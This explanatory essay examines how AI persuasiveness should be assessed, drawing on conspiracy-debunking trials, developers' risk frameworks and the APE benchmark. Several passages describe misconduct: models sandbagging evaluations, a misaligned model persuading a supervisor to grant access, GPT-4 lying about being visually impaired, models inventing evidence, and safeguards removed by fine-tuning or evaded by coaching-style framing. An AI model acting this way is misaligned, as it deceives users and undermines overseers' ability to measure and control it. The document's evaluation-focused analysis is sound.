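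In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues studied topics closer to those of the conspiracy trials. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing either two opposed AI advisers or a single one. They judged more accurately after hearing two. Those who already held mainstream views improved more than the sceptics.

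## Should persuasive capability count as dangerous in itself?

Before releasing a model, a company can measure how far the model moves people's beliefs, but it cannot know what users will ask the model to argue for. This is the main practical reason to treat a high persuasion score as a warning in itself, much as developers treat a high score on a hacking test. The main reason not to is that good explanations also move beliefs, so a model's score rises when it gets better at explaining things.

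Whether persuasive capability should count as dangerous depends largely on what the label leads developers to do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities before release and adds safeguards when a model passes a set threshold. It doesn't usually make the model worse at the task, noting that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Someone can therefore object to weakening a model's persuasive ability without objecting to measuring it.

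### Why capability might be the right target

In the bunking study, Costello and colleagues instructed their models to either promote or refute a conspiracy theory, and the two sets of instructions differed only in which side the model was to take. Anyone who controls a health chatbot's instructions could make it argue against vaccines with a similar edit.

A result from a beneficial trial is therefore also evidence about possible harm. Standard GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points, and the amount it could raise belief differed from that by only one point. The difference was larger for the version told to be truthful, but a propagandist would leave that instruction out.

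Capability also limits what a misuser can get out of a model in one conversation. A fraudster can rewrite a model's instructions or retrain it, so its default behaviour is a poor guide to what he could do with it. For the dangers it tracks, OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available supporting software, and treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". For persuasion, the true limit could be well above the test result. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, made open models more persuasive just by picking the best of several replies.

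The limit applies only to one conversation, though, and total harm also depends on how many people a model reaches. A model that moves ten million people by one point each causes far more total change than one that moves a thousand people by 12 points each. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, especially if it is part of a popular product.

The same reasoning applies to a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It might need to talk a supervisor into granting it access or ignoring a warning, and its chance of success would depend on its persuasive skill, however well it had behaved in earlier tests. Such a model might also argue badly during testing to get a reassuring score. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and plans either to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability.

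Persuasiveness is also practical to test. The fourth bunking experiment compared four leading models through short online conversations, whereas no experiment can show who will use those models next year or for what.

But a test is useful only if its score reflects the danger. OpenAI requires tests of the capabilities it tracks to "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and it is unclear whether a test that measures changes in belief does so. A model may move someone 12 points on a belief scale towards thinking the moon landings were staged and still be unable to persuade them to transfer their pension to a stranger.

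### Persuasion as a multiplier of deception

In the January 2026 version of the bunking study, Costello and colleagues gave another reason to worry about capability. They argued that persuasiveness multiplies the danger of deception, and expressed this as a formula:

P(AI deceives a person) = P(AI acts deceptively) × P(AI persuades the person, given that it acts deceptively)

Suppose a model tries to deceive people in 10 per cent of its conversations and succeeds half the time, so that it deceives people in 5 per cent of them. A successor that is just as honest but succeeds 80 per cent of the time would deceive people in 8 per cent of its conversations, and so do more damage.

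The formula is correct as a standard rule of probability, but its implications for testing are less clear. Halving the rate of deceptive behaviour reduces the product as much as halving the success rate does, and it leaves honest persuasion untouched. If a model never acts deceptively, the product is zero no matter how persuasive the model is, so on this reading the formula is a reason to work on honesty first.

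If a scammer orders a model to lie in every conversation and it obeys, the chance of deceiving someone equals the model's success rate, and only the model's skill limits the damage. This seems to me the best argument for testing persuasive capability, because a developer can train a model to be honest and still lose control over how other people instruct or retrain it.

The skill that matters for danger is success at deceiving people, which a general persuasion score may not measure. Standard GPT-4o argued about as effectively for conspiracy theories as against them, so a general score would roughly reflect its ability to deceive. But a general score would exaggerate the danger of a model that was excellent at explaining the truth and poor at persuading people of falsehoods.

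The two probabilities in the formula may also rise together. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, several changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An inaccurate claim is not necessarily deliberate deception, but a company that trained a model purely to persuade people could raise both probabilities.

The formula also requires a yes-or-no answer to whether the AI persuaded someone, while the experiments measure how far a person's belief moves along a scale. The participant whose belief in chemtrails went from 49 to 99 was plainly persuaded, but it is hard to say the same of someone who moved from 49 to 55. A tester would have to choose a cut-off, and the result would depend on that choice.

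Costello and colleagues dropped the formula from the July 2026 version. It still states the argument clearly, but it is not a finding because they never estimated its terms.

### Why a high score may be good news

When a woman wants antibiotics for a cold, one model might tell her that doctors advise against it. Another might explain that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics act on bacteria, then answer her question about why antibiotics seemed to work last winter. If only the second model changes her mind, it will score higher on a persuasion test. An assessor who treats that score as a measure of danger will rate the model that gave the better explanation as more dangerous.

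In *Just the Facts*, most of the persuasive effect disappeared when the model could not use facts or reasoning, and a model told to inform people was as persuasive as one told to persuade them. Much of what raises a persuasion score therefore seems to be what people want from a good adviser, although nobody has shown this for every subject.

The score is also the same whether a public health adviser uses the model to move parents 12 points towards vaccinating their children or a propagandist uses it to move them 12 points away.

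Limiting the capability would also reduce its benefits. If a developer halved GPT-4o's persuasive effect in both directions, its debunking effect would fall from 12.9 points to about 6.5. One way to weaken a model would be to stop it from using evidence and argument, but in *Just the Facts* that left GPT-4 with stories and emotional appeals, which are closer to the kind of influence people object to.

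This is a strong argument against capping persuasion but a weaker one against testing for it. A company that knows its model is persuasive might restrict certain uses or watch for abuse, while still letting the model explain antibiotics as well as it can. The truthfulness instruction in the bunking study was a safeguard that kept most of the benefit.

### What an average score hides

A persuasion test that ran in both directions could still produce a misleading score if the assessor averaged the results. For standard GPT-4o, the July figures give a mean shift of

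(11.9 + 12.9) ÷ 2 = 12.4 points,

and with the truthfulness instruction the mean is

(4.55 + 10.98) ÷ 2 ≈ 7.8 points.

The table adds two invented models with equal means and two real models from the fourth experiment. All figures are points on the 100-point belief scale.

| Model | Raises belief in a conspiracy theory by | Lowers it by | Mean | Advantage for debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
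| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.55 | 10.98 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Invented model A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Invented model B | 4 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 20.2 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 20.7 | 9.2 |

The truthfulness instruction cut GPT-4o's mean persuasive effect by 37 per cent, and almost four-fifths of the lost effect was persuasion towards conspiracy theories. An assessor who saw only the two means would not know where the loss fell. The mean would also have fallen to 7.8 points if the instruction had left bunking at 11.9 and cut debunking to 3.6, but the model would then have been much worse at debunking and no less useful to a propagandist.

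Any assessor who used the mean would give models A and B the same grade, and an alarm threshold of 10 points would flag both. But A is equally effective at arguing for and against conspiracy theories, while B is five times as effective at arguing against them as for them. A health agency would therefore prefer B, while a propagandist would prefer A because it is three times as effective as B at arguing for conspiracy theories.

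B's low figure for promoting conspiracy theories is reassuring only if B tried to persuade people and failed. If B often refused, someone could remove that safeguard, so the assessor would also need to know how often B tried, preferably from a version of the model that does not refuse.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same mean score, but in the figures from Costello and colleagues, Claude was better at promoting conspiracy theories and Gemini was better at debunking them. A ranking based on the mean would hide this difference.

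These differences are less precise than they look in the table. There are eight combinations of model and direction, so each figure comes from about 160 people, and by rough arithmetic its margin of error is probably around three or four points. Google also upgraded the Gemini model while the researchers were collecting data. Claude's lean towards bunking is the less certain of the two differences because it is smaller.

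The mean is useful only for measuring how easily people's minds can be moved, in either direction. It is exactly half of what Costello and colleagues call the "swing", the distance between where people end up after bunking and where they end up after debunking. Someone assessing danger would do better to look directly at persuasion towards falsehood.

### Biology and hacking have good uses too

Persuasion is "dual-use", meaning that the same ability serves good and bad purposes, just as biological knowledge can help someone find a cure or make a weapon. That isn't enough to exempt it from assessment, since developers already assess other dual-use abilities. OpenAI, for example, describes biology and cybersecurity as dual-use when explaining why it tracks them.

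Cybersecurity is the closer comparison, because finding an unknown flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the finder wants to repair it or exploit it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which concerned its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI wrote that models could strengthen defences and also enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* placed the model at the company's highest cyber level, "Critical". OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its safeguards even though defenders also need this skill.

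The comparison supports assessing persuasion, but it also shows what is wrong with a general persuasion score. OpenAI's tests for biological danger follow the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, rather than measuring how much biology a model knows. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model could do well in a university biology exam without coming near that threshold. An average shift in belief is more like the exam score, because it measures general ability rather than the ability to cause a particular harm.

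A persuasion test built on the same principle would set a specific harmful task. It might measure how often a model can get volunteers to send play money to an invented charity, or talk someone playing an engineer into switching off a monitoring system. It would also need to compare the model with a human con artist using older tools. A general belief test could still serve as an inexpensive first screen, and models that score high would then take these more direct tests.

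Safeguards are harder to design for persuasion than for the capabilities OpenAI tracks, where its listed safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and giving access only to trusted users. Hardly anyone needs help exploiting a power station's software, so a company can restrict that skill to vetted specialists without most customers noticing. But persuasion is part of ordinary advice about which laptop to buy or whether to see a doctor. A request for the strongest case that a vaccine is dangerous might come from a propagandist or from a nurse preparing for a difficult conversation.

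This weakens the case for handling persuasion exactly like cyberattacks. A company still has reason to measure how persuasive its models are, since it can't choose sensible safeguards without knowing that.

### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI treated persuasion as a capability of concern from the first version of its framework, in December 2023, listing it with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each category from "low" (not yet a significant problem) to "critical" (the maximum level of concern). By April 2025, its recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

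On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework, saying that the risks of persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion. It said that it already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and that it was continuing to study models' persuasive abilities and investigate misuse such as influence operations. It also thought that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its own contributions to these, including its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where images and other media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

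Labels showing where content came from can help someone judge a fake photograph. They are less relevant to a conversation with a chatbot, because participants in the conspiracy trials generally knew they were talking to an AI and changed their minds anyway. OpenAI's ban on political manipulation applies more directly, but it depends on the company noticing violations.

The more serious argument is based on OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability. The risk from the capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI does not explain how persuasion measures up to each criterion, but it points to its definition of severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

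The case for treating persuasion as dangerous looks weakest on severity. Persuading many people to distrust a vaccine could conceivably lead to thousands of deaths, but they would come gradually and have many other causes. None of the trials has shown an AI doing harm on close to this scale. That doesn't prove it can't happen, and OpenAI tracks other dangers before they have occurred.

"Net new" means that people could not already achieve the same result with older tools at the same scale and cost. Persuasion has a reasonable claim to meet this criterion. Human persuaders have long existed, which counts against it, but an individual propagandist could never hold a million personal conversations, and OpenAI's wording allows for differences in cost and scale.

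The last criterion is harder to judge. The immediate correction in the bunking study undid the damage, but outside an experiment perhaps nobody would know who needs correcting. If the persuasion influenced an election, a later correction would not change the result.

On balance, OpenAI could defend leaving persuasion out of its most demanding category, but it is harder to see why it also left persuasion out of the second. In 2025 the company created "Research Categories" for capabilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet all five criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological capability there and promised to develop better tests for everything on the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the omission of persuasion, writing that its inclusion had been one of the best features of the first version. He also criticised the general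 approach of trying to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail".

Other reactions were milder. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Although he wasn't discussing persuasion, his complaint is relevant because the modified GPT-4o in the first bunking experiment was a fine-tuned model.

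OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion separately, but still considers it as part of an attack. One of its Research Categories, long-range autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving away passwords or access.

### What OpenAI does now

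In May 2026 OpenAI brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of the framework's four risk categories is harmful manipulation, which it defines as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference.

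Harmful manipulation is narrower than the 2023 category, because it covers manipulation, not persuasive ability in general. The document sets out three levels of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical and biological threats, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand.

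Monitoring can catch things that a laboratory test would miss, such as a network of fake accounts using the same chatbot to attack a candidate. But it starts only after release, so it would not help with a model that misled an employee before then. It also works best when people use the model through the company's own service. The company could test the model before release and monitor it afterward, using the test results to help decide how closely to monitor.

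OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the new document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The immediate concerns were Astra's cyber abilities and a break-in by another OpenAI model at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten version by mid-November 2026, so the April 2025 decision on persuasion apparently still stands.

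OpenAI says that one place it addresses persuasion is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes a revision of 29 October 2026 organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under the revision, models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the revised text.

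These rules concern what a model tends to do, so they are little help in judging how persuasive it would be with its safeguards removed. Standard GPT-4o readily promoted conspiracy theories when researchers in the bunking study told it to. That version, from August 2024, predates the 2026 rules, so the result does not test them, but it does show why a written policy cannot replace measurement.

### Anthropic's position

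Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also been reluctant to make persuasion a formal threshold. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models might pose risks but made no commitments about them because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Later versions may differ on this. In his response to OpenAI's 2025 change, Mowshowitz complained that persuasion was missing from other companies' frameworks too, although Google now has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

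Anthropic had studied the capability earlier in 2024, when its researchers reported that arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, then its most advanced model, were about as persuasive as those written by people. They measured this by asking participants how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it, so the score had the same weakness as the others.

Anthropic left persuasion out because it was too poorly understood, a problem that researchers could solve by learning which test scores predict fraud or successful deception. OpenAI's main objection is that the harm is not severe enough. A better test would answer that objection only if it showed that a persuasive model could do damage on a much larger scale than anyone has yet observed.

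## Should assessments target harmful outcomes?

If persuasion is dangerous only when it does serious damage, assessors could test for that damage and ignore persuasiveness itself. A chatbot would pass if it talked a man out of believing the moon landings were fake, however persuasive it was, but fail if it talked him into sending his savings to a swindler or attacking a neighbour. This avoids the main fault of a general persuasion score, which goes up whether a model is explaining antibiotics or running a scam.

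### What makes an outcome harmful

El-Sayed and colleagues call the damage that results from persuasion "outcome harm" and distinguish it from the wrong done by a manipulative method. Akbulut and colleagues say it occurs only when the attempt changes what a person believes or does, and the change works against that person's own interests. A scam that nobody falls for therefore causes no outcome harm, and neither does a manipulative sales pitch that moves someone into a better pension.

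Even sound advice can cause outcome harm, depending on who receives it. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. An assessor usually can't know before release which user will ask.

The condition about the person's own interests is also too narrow. If a chatbot persuades a man to defraud his neighbour, he may profit, but that would be an odd reason to pass the chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues do count violence against someone else as an outcome harm, and a sensible assessment would include harm to everyone affected.

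### Why tests rarely observe harm

Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people. They instead used small stand-ins for harm, such as whether participants would give up part of a three-dollar bonus for a cause the model had argued for. A participant who gives a dollar to a cause she has come to support has changed her behaviour, but she isn't obviously worse off. Her donation is also weak evidence of whether she would hand over her pension.

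The choice of proxy for a harmful outcome can change an assessment's conclusion. In the fourth bunking experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote mock social media posts so that the study would not lead anyone to publish conspiracy theories. After debunking, the share of participants who would probably have posted in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 instead argued for the theory, each raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share who would probably have posted in favour rose by only about 9 points for each model, and neither rise was statistically significant.

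An assessor who measured only belief would conclude that these two models were at least as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The posts suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. That caution may not carry over to private decisions, such as skipping a child's vaccination, where people have no audience to worry about.

The worst harms are also rare, and some take a long time to appear. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him to end his life. Researchers could not have detected this danger in a ten-minute trial, and they cannot determine from a single case how much the chatbot contributed to the death.

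Even a large trial can easily miss a rare effect. About 6,700 of the 10,101 participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues talked to the model. If one conversation in 10,000 led to an act of violence, a trial of that size would have roughly an even chance of recording none. Among a million users, the same rate would mean about a hundred violent acts.

Small harms pose the opposite problem, because they may be common but too slight to detect. If a chatbot with ten million users lowered their flu vaccination rate from 50 to 49 per cent, 100,000 fewer people would be vaccinated. By rough arithmetic, a trial would need nearly 80,000 people to detect that difference reliably. Akbulut and colleagues cite this kind of accumulation as one reason to measure minor effects, but they concede that their experiments with individuals only partly address harm to society.

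The law can set an even higher threshold. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". The word "likely" lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed, but acting that early requires predicting significant harm from a model's behaviour. A test in which volunteers decide what to do with a three-dollar bonus provides little basis for that prediction. A definition based on significant harm is easier to apply after release, when investigators can examine what happened to users.

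### Testing what a model agrees to argue for

The main workable substitute for measuring harmful outcomes directly is to ask the model to argue for positions that would plainly be harmful for people to adopt, and record whether it complies. Nobody has to be persuaded, so the test can cover topics that no ethics board would allow in an experiment with people.

The best-known test of this kind is the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, or APE, which Kowal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts*. It has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories:

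- harmless opinions, such as which food is best
- harmless facts, such as that the earth orbits the sun
- controversial questions, such as when life begins
- conspiracy theories
- undermining human control, which covers arguments for giving AI more power
- plainly harmful acts, divided into physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture

The model being tested is told to persuade a user to believe a statement "as if your life depends on it". The user is also an AI. By default, GPT-4o plays a sceptic whose belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. The two models talk for three rounds.

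Another copy of GPT-4o then judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade the user in the assigned direction, regardless of whether it worked. A smaller model checks for explicit refusals, so each message counts as an attempt, a refusal or neither. The attempt rate is the share of messages that count as attempts, and the main comparisons use the first round.

The "neither" category is necessary because some responses neither refuse the request nor argue for the harm. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32b, an open model from Alibaba, to promote the online exploitation of minors, it argued that people should study predators' methods so they can stop them. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, argued that hitting strangers with a wrench might jolt society out of its complacency, and the judge counted that as an attempt to persuade.

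### Which models agreed

Kowal and colleagues tested twelve models. All of them argued for the harmless opinions and facts, and most also argued readily for conspiracy theories and either side of controversial questions. They differed most on the plainly harmful topics. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B refused almost every time. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in a majority of cases, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on most of the harmful topics.

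The researchers also rewrote each of the 100 plainly harmful topics as a direct request for help, such as help planning a mass murder. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests, but when told to persuade someone else to do the same things, it tried in 59 cases. OpenAI had evidently trained the model to refuse practical help with crimes, but that training did not extend to arguing that someone should commit one.

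The researchers also retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, using OpenAI's own service for customising models. The table gives the percentage of replies in which each version tried to persuade.

| Topic | Standard GPT-4o | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 91 | 100 |
| Physical violence | 83 | 100 |
| Human trafficking | 67 | 100 |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54 | 99 |
| Mass murder | 48 | 93 |

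The standard model averages about 69 per cent in this table, 59 in the experiment on direct requests and 64 in another part of the paper, so differences of ten points between models may mean little. But the gap between models that almost always refuse and models that usually comply is much too large to be noise.

Kowal and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of three researchers on a sample of messages chosen to include difficult cases. The judge's labels matched the majority's 84 per cent of the time overall and 77 per cent of the time on the plainly harmful topics. When Kowal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the judge with four others and also tried a different simulated user, GPT-4o's own attempt rate stayed between 56 and 74 per cent, so the finding that it argues for serious crimes doesn't seem to be an artefact of one judge.

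The judge could not tell how hard a model was trying to persuade, though. It was right 86 per cent of the time with two grades to choose from, but only 2 per cent of the time with 100. The test therefore records only whether a model tried, so a single half-hearted sentence and a page of skilful radicalisation may get the same score.

### What changed by 2026

The researchers told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings before publication. The next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to persuade, with drops of around 50 percentage points on the topics of physical violence and sexual assault of minors.

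*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful topics. They also refused 15 to 20 per cent of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control, which earlier models from the two companies had hardly ever refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including those about child sexual abuse, whereas the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro had been 35 per cent. Developers can evidently bring compliance with harmful requests close to zero, but the next release can reverse that progress.

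Also, a model that refuses to promote violence may still promote conspiracy theories. In the fourth bunking experiment, Costello and colleagues judged attempts by the same method and found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of bunking conversations, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5.2. Testing Claude only on murder and torture would not have revealed this.

### Willingness without success

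APE measures how often a model tries to persuade people and uses the topic as a proxy for how harmful success would be. Nobody has measured how often these attempts succeed on plainly harmful topics, and Kowal and colleagues say that doing so with human participants would be unethical. They argue that even a small success rate on a subject such as terrorism could cause serious harm, and that AI has already changed minds about conspiracy theories, vaccines and elections.

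That is a good reason to want models to refuse, but it's weaker evidence that models which don't refuse are dangerous. Shifting an undecided person's view of a conspiracy theory is very different from getting someone to attack strangers. The simulated user doesn't help much, because GPT-4o is guessing how a sceptic would react, whereas a terrorist recruiter would look for people who already sympathise with the cause.

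It may be easier to persuade people of positions that look less harmful. Almost nobody can be talked into torture, but many people might be talked into a bad investment or out of a medical check-up. If so, extreme topics are the best test of a company's safeguards but a poor guide to where most of the damage would occur.

Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro illustrates the difference between trying to manipulate people and succeeding. Kowal and colleagues report that Google found the model more inclined to manipulate than its predecessors but saw no evidence that it was more effective. They reply that the average effects had risen markedly and the study was too small to settle the matter, so the model had most likely become both more inclined to manipulate and better at it. That may be the best guess, but error bars as wide as those they describe are also compatible with no improvement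 in effectiveness.

A low attempt rate is also weak evidence about what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards, since the retrained GPT-4o argued for nearly everything.

### Refusals depend on the wording

Small changes to the instructions can also change how often a model attempts harmful persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on nearly all of the plainly harmful topics at first, but on 75 per cent after Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from its instructions, one calling the exercise a research study and the other telling it to persuade as if its life depended on it. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering had a larger effect, with an attempt rate of about 90 per cent on the low reasoning setting and 25 per cent on the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings.

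The role assigned to a model made less difference. In the 2025 experiments, Kowal and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B play roles including an online debater, a companion in a support forum, a social media influencer and a political strategist. The rates of attempted persuasion were broadly similar across roles.

*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write deliberately fallacious arguments, found much greater sensitivity to how a request was framed. Some models almost always refused to write a personal attack when the request was direct or political, but hardly ever refused when it was presented as a coaching exercise. The claim under discussion mattered much less, since average refusal rates across 80 claims ranged only from 19 to 30 per cent. At least 89 per cent of the arguments written for the coaching exercise were labelled as fallacies. The exercise may still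 be an easy way around a safeguard, because a propagandist could remove the labels in seconds, but the labels would also teach a student what was wrong with the argument.

A single attempt rate therefore applies to one model, with particular settings and one set of instructions. An assessor worried about misuse should try many wordings and report the highest rate, because a malicious user will keep trying until one works. Outsiders can do this for APE with Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version in a public collection of AI tests. This version lets them swap in other judges and simulated users.

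APE always instructs the model to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examines what models do without that instruction, partly because training a model for something harmless, such as recommending products, might make it pushier in general. In one set of results, no model tried to persuade on the plainly harmful topics.

### Who wrote the list of harms?

Hardly anyone will object to the label on plainly harmful topics such as torture. The researchers wrote these topics using a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, because ordinary models often refused, and then checked them by hand.

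But the list leaves out many of the harms that an outcome-based assessment should cover. Its five harmful subjects do not include fraud, self-harm or dangerous medical advice. El-Sayed and colleagues include economic, psychological, environmental and political damage among the possible harms of persuasion. An assessor could add topics for all of these, and Kowal and colleagues published their code partly to allow such additions. They acknowledge that the list may underrepresent harmful ideas specific to some cultures or regions.

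Adding topics gets harder as the harm becomes less obvious. The controversial category consists of 50 pairs of opposing statements, so a model that argues for everything will argue that life begins at conception and also that it begins at birth. To count either argument as harmful, the assessor would have to take a side, and people disagree about which kinds of persuasion are beneficial.

No list of topics can solve the calorie problem either. "You should count your calories" would look harmless on any list, and it is harmless for most people. "You should move your savings into this fund" is ordinary advice from an honest adviser but ruinous from a swindler. To tell the two cases apart, an assessor would have to know something about the fund, the customer and what the chatbot had told her about both.

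## Should assessments target deception?

An assessor can check what a chatbot told a customer about an investment fund without waiting to see what happens to her savings. If the chatbot truthfully said that the fund had lost money in two of the past five years, she had fair warning. On one view, a chatbot may try to change people's minds as long as its claims are true and its purpose is open. Tests should then look for false claims, hidden aims and false identities.

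If assessments target deception, the assessor doesn't have to decide which opinions are good for people. A chatbot could argue for or against nuclear power and pass either way, and it could explain antibiotics as persuasively as possible without being rated more dangerous. It would fail if it invented a safety record, posed as an impartial adviser while working for a power company, or lied about who it was. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) recounts a real case of false identity, in which GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

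### Checking claims in bulk

Persuasive models make too many claims for people to check by hand, so Costello and colleagues ran 95,707 claims from the first three bunking experiments through an automated process. A small OpenAI model split each of the chatbot's replies into factual claims, leaving out opinions and advice. It then picked out the claims that were specific enough to check and supported the chatbot's assigned side. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that searches the web, rated each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true), and the researchers counted anything below 40 as false.

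Suppose a chatbot writes that a laboratory found barium in rainwater over Ohio, that the sky has looked wrong for years, and that people should ask questions. Only the claim about barium is specific enough to check. If no such laboratory exists, that claim should score close to zero.

The table gives the share of each model's claims that were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory. Every model was allowed to invent evidence except the version told to be truthful.

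| Model | False claims (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (mostly declined to argue for the theory) | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6 |

When standard GPT-4o argued against the theories, 4.5 per cent of its claims were false, so general unreliability explains little of the 22.8 per cent. The truthfulness instruction cut the 22.8 per cent by about three-quarters. However, a model that makes few false claims can still be good at promoting falsehoods. Claude's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief in the theories more.

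Costello and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that the checker is reliable because its verdicts track those of professional fact-checkers. The correlation of 0.84 in the political experiments is high, but almost 30 per cent of the variation in one set of ratings is unexplained by the other. Web searches may also work less well for chemtrails than for British politics, because believers write many of the pages about chemtrails.

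The results also depend on which claims the researchers count. The average accuracy of standard GPT-4o's claims in favor of conspiracy theories fell from 77 in the January version of the study to 67.5 in the July version, probably because the later version leaves out background facts, which tend to be true. The cut-off for falsehood also matters, since a claim that scores 45 does not count as false.

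A percentage also gives every false claim the same weight. If a chatbot states 19 correct details about the Apollo programme and invents a confession by a man who built a film set for faking the Moon landings, only 5 per cent of its claims are false, but the confession may account for most of the persuasive effect.

### Misleading someone without a false sentence

Paltering can mislead people without any false claims. For example, a man who is unsure about the moon landings might ask a chatbot whether they could have been fake. It tells him that the flag moves in the footage, although the Moon has practically no air. When he asks about the original recordings, it says that NASA searched for the Apollo 11 tapes and concluded that it had probably erased and reused them. When he asks whether anyone could have filmed such scenes in the 1960s, it says that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its convincing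 views of the lunar surface, came out in 1968, and that the American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. The man concludes that the landings were probably fake.

Every statement the chatbot made is true, so a checker that rates each one separately should find nothing wrong. But the chatbot left out that a rod held the flag out and that the flag swung because the astronauts were twisting the pole. It also did not mention that copies of the television broadcast survive, or that Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock, which scientists in many countries have studied.

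Costello and colleagues call the accuracy of each claim "local" truth and the accuracy of the conclusion "global" truth. The web-searching model also rated the participants' theories, and judged 91 per cent false and 2 per cent true. An assessor could combine the two ratings and look for conversations in which nearly every claim is accurate but the conclusion is false. This would catch the chatbot in the moon example, but it would be much less useful for arguments about abortion or tax, where nobody can look up the right conclusion.

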